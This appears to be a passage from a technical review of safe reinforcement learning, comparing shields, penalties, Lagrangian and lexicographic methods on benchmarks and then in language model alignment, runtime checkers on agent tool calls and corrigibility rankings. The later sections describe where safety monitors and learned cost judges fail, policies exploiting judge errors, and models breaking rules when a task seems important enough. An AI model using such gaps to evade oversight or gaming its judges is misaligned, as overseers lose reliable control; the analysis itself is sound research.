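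Many comparisons use three to five random seeds. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method in their suite with 20 seeds to see how many are enough. With two seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the final score extended about 90 per cent of the mean in each direction. It shrank to 40 per cent with three seeds and 22 per cent with five, and narrowed little with more. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30 per cent with 20 seeds. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar scores, so a small error bar from three runs does not show that the estimate is precise.

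In the SB-TRPO comparison, PPO-Lagrangian had a mean safety probability of 0.57 in Swimmer Velocity, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across the five seeds. The mean describes individual runs poorly because some were nearly always safe and others were hardly ever safe.

The ranking of methods can depend on settings unrelated to safety. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the limit on how far PPO may change the policy per update from 0.3 to 0.1, three methods' rewards on a pushing task rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, overtaking FOCOPS. Different implementations of the same algorithm also give different results. When Ji and colleagues compared SafePO with OpenAI's earlier code on the easiest version of Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 1.50 times the permitted limit in SafePO and 0.77 times the limit in the older code, where it also earned more reward.

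Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. *Incentivizing Safer Actions* keeps the cost limit at 25 but gives its own algorithm a different safety setting in each of the three suites. With the setting chosen for Safety-Gymnasium, the policy often exceeded the limit but earned much more reward. Wagner and colleagues used one safety bias for all tasks, which is fairer, but they chose it after trying several values. They left the baselines at the default settings of a library whose usual cost limit is 25.

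The benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues has less of this problem because they tuned each method and were not promoting a new algorithm. They used a cost limit of 25 and ten seeds. Across 24 combinations of task and difficulty, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit 23 times but had the highest reward among the safe methods only twice. P3O met the limit 17 times and had the highest reward eight times, while FOCOPS met it 20 times and had the highest reward six times. FOCOPS was therefore one of the strongest methods here, although it was one of the less safe under Wagner and colleagues' zero limit. Plain PPO, which ignores cost, still met the limit three times, so the limit hardly constrained anything on a few tasks.

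*Violations in training.* A final score doesn't count violations during training. A robot that trains for 20 million steps in 1,000-step episodes, and stays within a cost limit of 25 in every episode, can still accumulate up to 500,000 units of cost. Wagner and colleagues explicitly assume training in a simulator or a controlled environment, but on a real robot this could mean half a million steps in contact with an obstacle. Tomilin and colleagues report violations during training as well as final scores, so a designer can compare methods on both.

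Scores from the end of training can also differ from scores in tests of the finished policy. For PPO-Lagrangian on the medium MetaDrive task, Tetteh and Fleming recorded an average cost of 39.7 at the end of training and 176.4 in separate tests. One difference was that the agent sampled actions from its policy during training but always took the action at the center of the policy's distribution in the tests. The SB-TRPO scores come from training episodes, so they may not exactly match those of a policy run without this randomness.

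A typical cost signal is 1 for any contact with a hazard, whether the robot grazes it or drives straight through it. Summing such costs treats many harmless touches as equal to one serious accident. The graded costs in the newer suite help, but someone still has to decide how much worse the accident is. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not transfer to complex real applications and that their tasks do not fully cover safety for people who work alongside a robot. Even in simulation, when Tomilin and colleagues replaced exact sensor readings with camera images, no method they tried, including unconstrained PPO, learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight tasks.

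## Experiments that compare the formulations directly

Most benchmark tables rank constrained methods against each other. Fewer experiments compare a shield with a penalty or a Lagrange multiplier on the same task. In those that do, the shield usually has fewer violations, but it often starts with safety rules, a simulator or a backup controller that the other methods lack. Some of its advantage may therefore come from those extra resources rather than from the formulation.

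### A shield, a penalty and a multiplier in LogiCity

Ascari and colleagues tested Probabilistic Option Shielding (POS) in LogiCity, a simulated city laid out on a grid. POS estimates the safety of a whole manoeuvre instead of a single action. A car starts in a fixed cell and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a fixed goal, discounted by the number of steps it took. Half of the episodes take place at school time, when pedestrians stand on the shortest route. A violation ends the episode.

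The large map has 43 by 43 cells, eight pedestrians and a military zone that is always off limits, so the safe route involves a long detour. The small map has 23 by 23 cells and three pedestrians. At each step on the small map, there is a 30 per cent chance that the car repeats its previous action instead of the one the agent chose, so a car that brakes late may fail to stop.

POS and the three baselines most similar to it learned with PPO and chose among the same four manoeuvres, each of which drives in one direction to the next intersection. One of these baselines had no safety mechanism, one received a fixed penalty for each violation, and one used a Lagrange multiplier. A fourth baseline applied a probabilistic logic shield to single actions. Each method trained for 500,000 steps with ten seeds.

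Only the shields had the safety rules, in a logic program that correctly stated which cells were forbidden. With these rules and noise-free sensor readings of the four neighbouring cells, they could reject a dangerous action before the car took it. The penalty and multiplier agents observed only their position and whether it was school time, so they had to learn about each danger by encountering it.

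POS learns how safe each manoeuvre is, either in a separate phase before training (pretrained) or during training (online). The table shows how much each version reduced the total number of violations.

| Map | Compared with | Pretrained | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | no safety mechanism | to near zero | by 87% |
| Large | Lagrange multiplier | to near zero | by 83% |
| Small | Lagrange multiplier | by 99% | by 80% |
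| Small | fixed penalty | by 99% | by 79% |
| Small | shield on single actions | by 98% | by 75% |

On the small map, every method found a nearly optimal route. On the large map, the penalised agent and the agents that chose single actions never learned to reach the goal. The counts appear to omit any violations during pretraining, so the online version gives a better measure of what the shield adds.

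Because a violation ends the episode before the car has earned any reward, the safe route on the large map is the best one even for an agent that ignores safety. The experiment therefore mostly measures how many violations a method commits while it learns, and provides little information about how the method trades safety against reward.

Ascari and colleagues also published their search for good settings, which tried six penalties between 0.1 and 1.0 with five seeds each. On the large map, all six gave a return of zero, with about 140 to 147 violations per run. The penalties did not change which route was best, because the safe route incurs none. Early in training, the agent probably incurred penalties often and reached the goal rarely, and so learned not to head for it. The agent without a penalty did reach the goal, so a penalty far below 0.1, which the search did not include, might have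 worked.

The Lagrange multiplier was sensitive to its step size. With a cost limit of zero on the large map, the results over three seeds were:

| Step size | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.607 | 817 |
| 0.02 | 0.405 | 638 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 | 370 |
| 0.15 | 0.000 | 206 |

A return of 0.405 is two thirds of 0.607, and 0.203 is one third. The reported standard errors are also consistent with three, two, one and none of the three runs solving the task. A larger step size thus made training more likely to fail completely, rather than making the driver slightly more cautious, and the failed runs had fewer violations.

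For the main comparison, they chose the setting with the fewest violations among those that solved the task, which had a return of 0.602 and 773 violations. The online shield's 83 per cent reduction would leave about 130 violations if the ten final runs were similar. That is close to the number for the penalised agents, but the shielded agent also reached the goal. On the small map, the multiplier setting made little difference, since all of them gave a return between 0.70 and 0.75 with 77 to 95 violations.

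### Shields that start with no extra knowledge

Goodall and Belardinelli ran a more even comparison with RECREG on Safety Gym, where a robot has to reach a series of goals and sees only camera images. All the methods build on DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. The shield also has to learn its backup policy and its predictions of danger from experience, rather than being given them in advance.

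Its main baseline was an augmented Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with a squared penalty. AMBS is an earlier shield that also uses a learned model. The table gives the average return and the share of steps with a violation, over five seeds.

| Method | PointGoal1 | PointGoal2 | CarGoal1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 22.2 / 0.056 | 20.6 / 0.188 | 17.4 / 0.084 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 19.1 / 0.011 | 12.7 / 0.034 | 11.2 / 0.044 |
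| AMBS | 16.7 / 0.004 | 6.4 / 0.013 | 7.3 / 0.006 |
| RECREG | 17.3 / 0.005 | 7.9 / 0.021 | 7.6 / 0.004 |

PointGoal2 adds vases to the hazards of PointGoal1, and CarGoal1 replaces the simple robot with one that is harder to steer. In PointGoal1, RECREG had 55 per cent fewer violations than the augmented Lagrangian and earned 9 per cent less. On the harder tasks, its return was lower by about a third or more. Both shields were far safer than the agent without a safety mechanism but earned less than half as much on those tasks.

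The three differences in violations between RECREG and the augmented Lagrangian have the same sign, but none exceeds 1.4 standard errors. Five seeds per task are too few to establish the size of the effect.

The methods also had different safety targets. RECREG allowed any action with a predicted violation probability of up to 0.01, while the Lagrangian method had a cost limit of 1. A tolerance of 0.01 per step adds up to 10 over a 1,000-step episode, so RECREG's safety theorem guarantees nothing here. With a stricter limit, the Lagrangian agent might have matched RECREG's violations and return. The table therefore does not show which method offers the better trade-off.

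Results differed in the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen and never be hit. Under this rule, RECREG scored 3,140 points, compared with 706 for the augmented Lagrangian and 2,440 for the agent without a safety mechanism. RECREG also had less than half as many violations as the augmented Lagrangian, which had more than the unprotected agent. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that following this rule is close to playing well.

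Another rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG scored 2,700 and the augmented Lagrangian scored 580, with violation rates too similar to distinguish. So shielded agents do not always earn less reward, and whether they do depends partly on whether the dangerous behaviour would have earned any.

PROSH, the shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, also starts without a model, simulator or backup policy. Its results on the robot tasks described earlier are further evidence that a shield can be fairly safe in practice without prior knowledge.

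### The same shield with and without a model

RECREG has versions with and without a known model, so it can also be used to measure how much prior knowledge helps. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the versions that learn from experience on nine combinations of small tasks and safety rules, with ten seeds. Each combination required a safety probability between 0.95 and 0.99.

On average, model-free RECREG reached the required probability in five of the nine cases. Q-learning with a fixed penalty and TRPO with a multiplier each did so in four, and PPO with a multiplier in three. The paper's claim that RECREG matched its target in almost all cases is more favourable than these counts. In the four cases where both model-free RECREG and Q-learning with a fixed penalty reached the required probability, Q-learning earned at least as much reward in three.

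Agents sometimes scored well on safety by doing nothing. In a task that required crossing a bridge, agents trained with CPO or with PPO and a multiplier met the safety target but earned no reward, while those trained with RECREG or the fixed penalty almost always crossed safely.

The value of a model shows most clearly in a small version of Pac-Man that required a safety probability of 0.99.

| Method | Transition probabilities | Safety probability | Return |
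|---|---|---|---|
| RECREG | known | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| RECREG | estimated from experience | 0.984 | 0.063 |
| RECREG | not used | 0.894 | 0.912 |
| PPO with a multiplier | not used | 0.891 | 0.978 |
| Q-learning with a fixed penalty | not used | 0.883 | 0.925 |

All three versions of RECREG use the same rule to replace actions. Knowing the transition probabilities reduced the accident probability from 0.106 to 0.003. Without this knowledge, the shield was about as unsafe as the multiplier and earned less. The version that estimated the probabilities was safer but earned almost nothing. In this task, knowing the probabilities made a much larger difference than the choice between a shield and a multiplier.

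Shields can also perform differently when given the same information. The version of RECREG with known probabilities earned more reward in four tasks than the risk-budget shield, which also needs those probabilities. The risk-budget shield has a theoretical advantage, because RECREG's limit on each step can exclude the best policy, but having to choose a budget for every possible next state makes learning harder. Each shield's safety probability was slightly below the target in one of the four tasks, a different task for each shield.

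### Shields with a simulator or a backup controller

Oh and colleagues compared their two safety filters with CPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC) on modified Safety-Gymnasium tasks. A simulated car either reached for a fixed goal among four pillars or drove round a circle inside a square wall. The filtered agents also learned with SAC. Unfiltered SAC received no separate penalty for a violation, but the violation ended the episode, so the agent lost any later reward. They ran each method with five seeds, and the main comparison covers 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task.

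The filter that simulates the fallback policy had no violations, and the one that relies on a learned estimate had fewer than either CPO or unfiltered SAC. Both filtered agents earned at least as much reward as unfiltered SAC. In the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter learned fastest and earned the most. High rewards there require moving fast close to the wall, so an unfiltered agent often crashes while it explores, whereas the filter keeps the agent on trajectories that can still earn reward.

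CPO's return was much lower after the same number of steps. When Oh and colleagues trained it to convergence, its return caught up with the simulating filter's in the goal task but stayed lower in the circle task.

The counts of zero violations cover only the task policy's training. Both filters also rely on a fallback policy that was trained beforehand for 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the task policy in the goal task. This extra training may be worthwhile, since one fallback policy can serve many tasks in the same environment, but a designer who has to learn everything on a real robot cannot ignore it. The simulating filter also needs access to a simulator at every step.

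The comparison with CPO has further problems. Unlike SAC, CPO does not reuse old data, so it usually needs more steps. Its network had 64 neurons per layer, while the SAC networks had 256. The main text, however, says all methods had the same capacity. Comparing SAC with and without a filter is more informative because both use the same learning algorithm.

A shield can also start with a hand-designed controller, as the Gaussian-process shield does. Goodall and Belardinelli compared it with CPO and PPO with a multiplier, neither of which had such a controller. The table shows returns and the probability of a safe episode at the end of training for five of the ten tasks, with five runs each.

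| Task | Gaussian-process shield | CPO | PPO with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole at a target speed | 30.7 / 1.00 | 152 / 0.98 | 171 / 0.81 |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 91.3 / 1.00 | -30.4 / 0.995 | 73.2 / 0.88 |
| Navigate past a badly placed obstacle | 22.9 / 1.00 | 15.3 / 0.94 | 34.2 / 0.00 |
| Drive under a speed limit | 23.0 / 1.00 | 22.9 / 0.97 | 22.9 / 0.00 |
| Hop without falling | 1,000 / 1.00 | 1,005 / 0.98 | 624 / 0.00 |

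By the end of training, the shielded agent had a perfect safety score in all ten tasks, compared with two for CPO and one for PPO with a multiplier. The return lost to shielding varied widely. In the pole task, the shielded agent earned about a fifth of CPO's return. Under the speed limit it lost no return, and the agent that always broke the limit did not earn more by doing so.

The paper calls this comparison "not directly fair" because of the backup controller. The return of 1,000 in the hopping task measures only that controller, since the learned policy never acted. The scores also leave out the shield's violations early in training.

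The same experiment included two older shields that knew the exact dynamics and ran without noise. They had perfect safety scores too, but earned less reward than the Gaussian-process shield in five of the ten tasks. All three shields combine the learned policy with a trusted controller, which suggests that the controller contributes more to safety in these tasks than an exact model does.

### Lexicographic agents and constrained methods

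*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* includes an early comparison of lexicographic agents with constrained methods on three tasks, CartSafe, GridNav and Intersection. The agent mentioned earlier that was safest but earned no reward came from GridNav.

With strict priority for safety, that return of zero might be exactly what the designer asked for. It might also be a learning failure, if another policy was equally safe and earned more. Distinguishing these cases requires calculating the lowest achievable risk, in addition to measuring safety and return.

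The paper notes that the two kinds of method generally have different solutions, even after perfect training. In the three-route example, the lexicographic robot is safer and the constrained robot earns more reward, so neither is better on both measures. A more useful test would set the constrained method's risk limit to the level of risk the lexicographic agent reached, and then compare their rewards.

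The constrained methods have the advantage of prior knowledge in this comparison. They need a cost limit, which a designer can set sensibly only with some idea of what the environment allows. The lexicographic algorithms do not need a limit.

The SB-TRPO benchmark by Wagner and colleagues is in effect a later comparison of the same kind, because SB-TRPO aims for the lexicographic solution. Its result also depended on the limit given to the constrained methods.

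### What a fair comparison would hold equal

The experiments look more consistent when sorted by how much knowledge the shield had and its rivals lacked.

| Shield | Extra knowledge | Violations compared with a constrained method | Return compared with a constrained method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process shield | backup controller and its safe region | none at the end of training | from a fifth of CPO's to well above it |
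| Simulating filter | simulator and a trained fallback policy | none during task training | equal or higher |
| POS, online | rules and sensors | 80 to 83% fewer | about equal |
| RECREG on Safety Gym | none | 37 to 92% fewer, with wide error margins | 9 to 38% lower |
| RECREG without a model in Pac-Man | none | about the same | 7% lower |

When the shield has less extra knowledge, its safety advantage becomes smaller or less certain, and its return tends to fall behind. The tasks also differ, so the table alone does not prove that knowledge is the cause. The Pac-Man results are stronger evidence because the task and the shielding rule stayed the same.

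The three-route example shows how missing information can look like a weakness of a formulation. Suppose a shielded robot receives the three accident probabilities, while a robot with a multiplier has to estimate them by taking each route 1,000 times and will have about 160 accidents doing so. If the second robot had received the same probabilities, it could have solved its linear programme before its first run and avoided the trial runs.

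Researchers can equalize what the methods know by withholding knowledge from the shield, as on Safety Gym, or by giving it to every method. In LogiCity, the penalty and multiplier agents could have received the same sensor readings and been penalized, before any collision happened, for the risk that the logic program calculates. A Lagrangian method could start training from a policy that imitates the shield's backup controller.

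Comparisons should also match training effort, counting the steps and violations needed to train a backup policy or a safety estimate. Computing time is harder to equalise. On the large LogiCity map, online POS took 156 seconds per 100,000 steps, compared with 115 for the multiplier. RECREG took about twice as long to train as unshielded DreamerV3.

Testing each method at a single setting is rarely enough to compare them. If one method is safer and another earns a higher return, the second might produce the same result as the first under a stricter limit. Testing each method at several limits would let readers compare returns at the same violation rate.

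The formulations also differ in what the designer has to deploy. Goodall and Belardinelli found that the policy trained with the Gaussian-process shield was still unsafe without it at the end of training, so the shield and its backup controller have to be deployed too. An agent that has learned to be safe from a penalty needs no extra components at run time, but nothing stops it if it makes a mistake.

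LogiCity and the RECREG tests on small tasks both compare penalties, constraints and shields, but neither includes a lexicographic agent. Adding one would not be enough for a good test of all four formulations, because on the large LogiCity map the safe route is also the most rewarding. All four formulations therefore have the same best solution there and differ only in how well the agent learns it.

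The three-route example can distinguish the formulations because the best route depends on which one is used. If researchers gave every method the same information and learning algorithm in a larger task with this structure, they could attribute differences in the results to the formulations.

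## The four formulations in language model training and deployment

All four formulations appear in work on large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. A language model is a policy whose state is the conversation so far and whose action is a response. No sensor measures harm in a text, so developers usually train a second model to score it. Any guarantee about harm then applies to that model's scores, which may be wrong.

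The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to maximize this score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two models.

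### Safe RLHF and its learned cost

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought the constrained formulation to language models. In ordinary RLHF, raters compare two responses and give one overall preference. In this study, raters instead labelled each response as safe or harmful, then ranked the two separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

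The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings and the labels train a cost model $C$, which minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big).$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful of the two responses, $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a safe one, and $\sigma$ converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. The first term ranks the two responses by harmfulness, and the other two push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

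Dai and colleagues started by requiring every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they instead limited the average cost, $\mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$, and solved the problem with the Lagrangian loop.

This replacement weakens the safety requirement more here than in the three-route example, where the average cost equals the accident probability. The cost model's scores have no fixed range, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If nine responses score $-2$ and one scores $+10$, the average is $-0.8$. This average satisfies the constraint with $d = 0.5$, although one response in ten is harmful.

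"Safe RLHF" reports training Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. The share of responses to the test prompts that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Each round also used new comparisons, and from the second round on, the researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. The drop therefore reflects the whole procedure, not just the effect of the Lagrange multiplier.

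The cost model classified 95.6 per cent of test responses correctly in the first round but only about 85 per cent in the later two. An error rate of about 15 per cent is too high to confirm that only 2.45 per cent of responses are harmful, so the human labels were essential.

### Fixed weights on helpfulness and harmlessness

The penalty formulation trains on $R - \nu C$ with a fixed weight $\nu$. Dai and colleagues tested seven weights against their own method, Safe RLHF, using GPT-4 to judge the responses. Training neglected harmlessness at weights of 0.01 and 0.5, and helpfulness at weights of 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did. They tried no weights between 2 and 5, so a finer search might have closed the gap.

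The KL penalty also removes one of the theoretical arguments against fixed weights. With that penalty, the best policy for a given weight $\lambda$ is unique:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. Suppose the robot in the three-route example originally takes each route equally often, and $\beta = 1$. As $\lambda$ rises, the accident probability then falls gradually, from 0.065 at $\lambda = 60$ to 0.034 at $\lambda = 80$, instead of jumping from 0.10 to 0.01. A weight of about 69.1 gives exactly 0.05 and an expected reward of 6.53, slightly below the 6.67 of the constrained optimum. A fixed weight can therefore reach the limit, but the designer still has to find the right one.

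*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this to find the weight by minimising the dual function, which depends on a single number, and applies that weight when the model generates responses. The derivation assumes fixed reward and cost models with bounded scores, but does not require the scores to be correct.

Ramirez and colleagues warn that a language model trained with a fixed penalty may produce a few unsafe responses in return for a little more helpfulness, even if the requirement was to produce none. A limit on the average cost allows this too.

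### Newer constrained methods and the same old judge

The KL penalty also provides the curvature that was missing in the three-route example, where the multiplier oscillated. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies a version of the loop with several constraints and proves that the final policy converges, not just the average policy over training.

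Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty on the excess over the limit:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\{J_C(\pi) - d,\; 0\}.$$

They state that the excess is at most $\epsilon$ if the weight $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. If rewards can be negative, the weight has to be twice as large, because breaking the limit can then raise the expected reward by up to $2R_{\max}$. They chose a moderate weight by experiment rather than from $R_{\max}$.

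In 1,172 comparisons, human evaluators favoured the new method over Safe RLHF 54 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 59 per cent for harmlessness, counting each tie as half a win. The model trained with the new method also gave safe answers to 106 of 120 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. However, Pandit and colleagues judged the jailbreak answers with the same cost model they had used in training the new method. They also changed the cost model and the objective at the same time, so the results do not show that a fixed penalty works better than a multiplier.

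They gave 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF to both cost models. The new one classified 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of these. Safe RLHF's own cost model classified only 94 as safe and rejected at least 628 that the experts considered safe. Even with the same limit and algorithm, a constraint based on one cost model is therefore very different from a constraint based on the other.

Pandit and colleagues attribute the problem partly to sensitivity to keywords and partly to the ranking term. The keyword explanation is more convincing. For example, the old model classified a refusal as unsafe when it contained the words "dangerous and unethical". For the ranking term, they argue that the comparisons can push a safe response above zero because five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. But the formula of Dai and colleagues includes the labels of both responses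 in every comparison, so there are two label terms for each comparison. If the scores could be set independently and the rankings agreed with the labels, the safe response with the highest score would always end up below zero.

Several other methods rely on the same family of reward and cost models. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses a cost model from the Safe RLHF team for both training and evaluation, so the evaluation cannot show whether the policy has learned to exploit that model's errors. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses reward and cost signals from that team. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that process images, with new preference data.

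### Runtime checks on tool calls

A language model agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a function, such as one that cancels a booking. A runtime checker acts as a shield by examining each call before it runs and blocking any that break a rule.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a checker for customer service agents. On $\tau^2$-bench, a set of simulated service tasks with written company policies, the checker stopped 411 tool calls for coming at the wrong time, mostly before the agent had identified the customer or looked up the record. It stopped another 313 because the policy never allows them, such as a call to cancel a non-refundable ticket.

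Counts of blocked calls do not show how many blocks were justified. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) reports an earlier test that applied general-purpose monitoring rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks but also 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. If one run in 100 were an attack, only about one in 42 flagged runs would be an attack.

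Rules written for a specific policy should do better, but their measured false alarm rate depends on the standard used to judge what the policy permits. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into checks on tool calls. An independently written set of rules also prohibited all 228 calls that the checks refused in the airline tasks and 153 of the 159 refused in the retail tasks. A language model that read the full policy disagreed with the checks much more often. It reviewed refusals from runs where the agent had completed its task without the checks, and judged 21 of 43 airline calls and 36 of 66 retail calls permissible.

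That sample probably overstates the false alarm rate, because an agent that completes its task has usually followed the policy. The judge also made mistakes. In six disputed retail cases, the transcripts showed that the refusals were correct. In three airline cases, however, the checker refused a cabin upgrade that the policy allowed.

A checker can also reduce violations by making the agent do less. With *NOMOS*, the airline agent made a third as many changes to the booking data as it did without it. The retail agent made about as many changes as before and safely completed no fewer tasks.

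Blocking calls can also help an agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that using short programs to check a call's arguments against the database can raise the success rate. In its benchmark, a wrong change to the database can make a task impossible to complete, so blocking that change keeps the task achievable.

### Which assumptions of classical shields fail

A classical shield needs a model of everything that could happen after an action. No such model exists for an agent with general-purpose tools. In a second benchmark, where attackers try to misuse the agent, 13 per cent of the calls that *LEANGUARD* stopped used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands. Stopping every such call is safe but also excludes harmless actions, as assuming very strong gusts does for the drone.

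The state can also change between the check and the action, for example if another employee edits the same booking. A checker that blocks every call that was based on outdated information would cause false alarms, because many changes do not affect whether the call is still appropriate.

The safety rule is no longer exact either. Someone has to translate a policy written in ordinary language into code, and the mistaken refusals of cabin upgrades show how the translation can go wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that deterministic rules can be wrong. They produce the same verdict on the same call every time, but they may misstate the policy or leave out a case.

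*AgentTrust* (2026) applies 170 rules and passes ambiguous cases to a language model, so those verdicts again depend on a learned judge. It gave the right verdict in 95.0 per cent of 300 scenarios that its developers wrote, and the wrong one in the other 15. Its accuracy could be lower on scenarios written by other people.

Finally, refusing a call is not always a safe fallback. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's flight to book another, and the checker then blocks the new booking because the fare breaks a rule. Each decision may be correct on its own, but the customer has no flight. A classical shield would have blocked the cancellation unless an acceptable next step was certain to exist.

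*AgentTrust* suggests safer alternatives when it blocks a call and recognises seven multi-step attack patterns. A list of known patterns is much weaker than a computed winning region, because it covers only sequences that somebody has thought of.

### Ranked safety objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a ranking for corrigible agents, which accept correction and shutdown. From highest to lowest priority, the agent should:

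1. wait for human approval before acting;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid irreversible effects;
5. do its task.

Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the agent maximises a weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$ with decreasing weights. For a single step, the weights must satisfy

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5.$$

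$B$ is the largest absolute value of the task utility. The last condition works only if $c_{\min}$ is the score of the mildest side effect the agent should avoid. With $B = 1$ and $c_{\min} = -0.5$, weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 are enough.

Such modest weights are enough because every violation incurs at least a fixed penalty. If side effects could be arbitrarily small, no finite weights would reproduce a strict ranking, as in the earlier example of the robot that chose its speed.

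Strict priority for approval also has a practical drawback. Under the theorem, the agent must ask before every action whenever asking is possible, so a coding agent would need permission for each command.

Nayebi extends the result to tasks with several steps, but only under a restrictive condition. Each of three safety margins calculated from the weights must exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $B_{\max} = \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$. If the smallest margin is $\Delta$, the definitions imply that $\alpha_1$ is at least $2\Delta$ and that $\alpha_2$, $\alpha_3$ and $\alpha_4$ are each at least $\Delta$. $B_{\max}$ is therefore at least $5\Delta$, so the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below $1/11$.

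An agent with such a discount factor would value a reward one step away less than a tenth as much as an immediate one. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as the discount factor approaches 1, but this also raises $B_{\max}$, so the limit of $1/11$ still holds.

Learned judges weaken the guarantee further. Nayebi proposes scoring truthfulness with an automatic fact checker, for example. The abstract describes the judges' error as a mean squared error, but the theorem requires a bound on the largest error over all possible histories, which ordinary testing cannot establish. The bound on the probability of failure also multiplies the errors by a number that grows with the length of the task. That number is more than 500 billion for a ten-step task with a discount factor of 0.05.

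### Rankings written in text

Developers also state priorities in documents that describe how their models should behave. Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that Microsoft published a draft code for its in-house models on 14 September 2026. Revell (2026) writes in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, is 37 pages long and should guide model development from 2027.

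The draft, which Microsoft AI has opened to public consultation, sets boundaries for the models' behaviour. Revell reports that it aims to keep people in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). A developer could state such an aim as a ranking, for example by writing that human control comes before finishing a task.

In the lexicographic methods described earlier, the algorithm enforces the ranking, so no increase in the reward for a less safe action changes the agent's choice. A written statement that human control comes first does not guarantee this by itself, because the model's behaviour depends on how training turns the statement into scores.

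If developers train on one overall score for how well a response follows the code, they are again using a single reward. Skalse and Abate proved that no single Markovian reward reproduces a lexicographic ranking except in trivial cases. A model trained this way may follow the ranking in most situations but violate it when the task seems important enough. Developers can test for this by checking whether the model breaks a rule more often as the benefit of breaking it grows.

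Software outside the model can enforce the parts of a written ranking that are precise enough to program. For example, an operator can end the model's process whether or not the model accepts shutdown. Deciding whether a particular plan undermines human control requires judgement, so an algorithm that ranks plans by that criterion needs a judge to assess them.

Suppose a program generated several responses, discarded those that a cost model classified as harmful, and returned the most helpful of the rest. It would always put safety before helpfulness only if the cost model's classifications were correct. In the test by Pandit and colleagues, the newer cost model passed 786 responses, of which experts considered 72, or about 9 per cent, unsafe. Choosing the most helpful response could raise that share, because a detailed answer to a dangerous question is often both more helpful and more harmful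 than a refusal.
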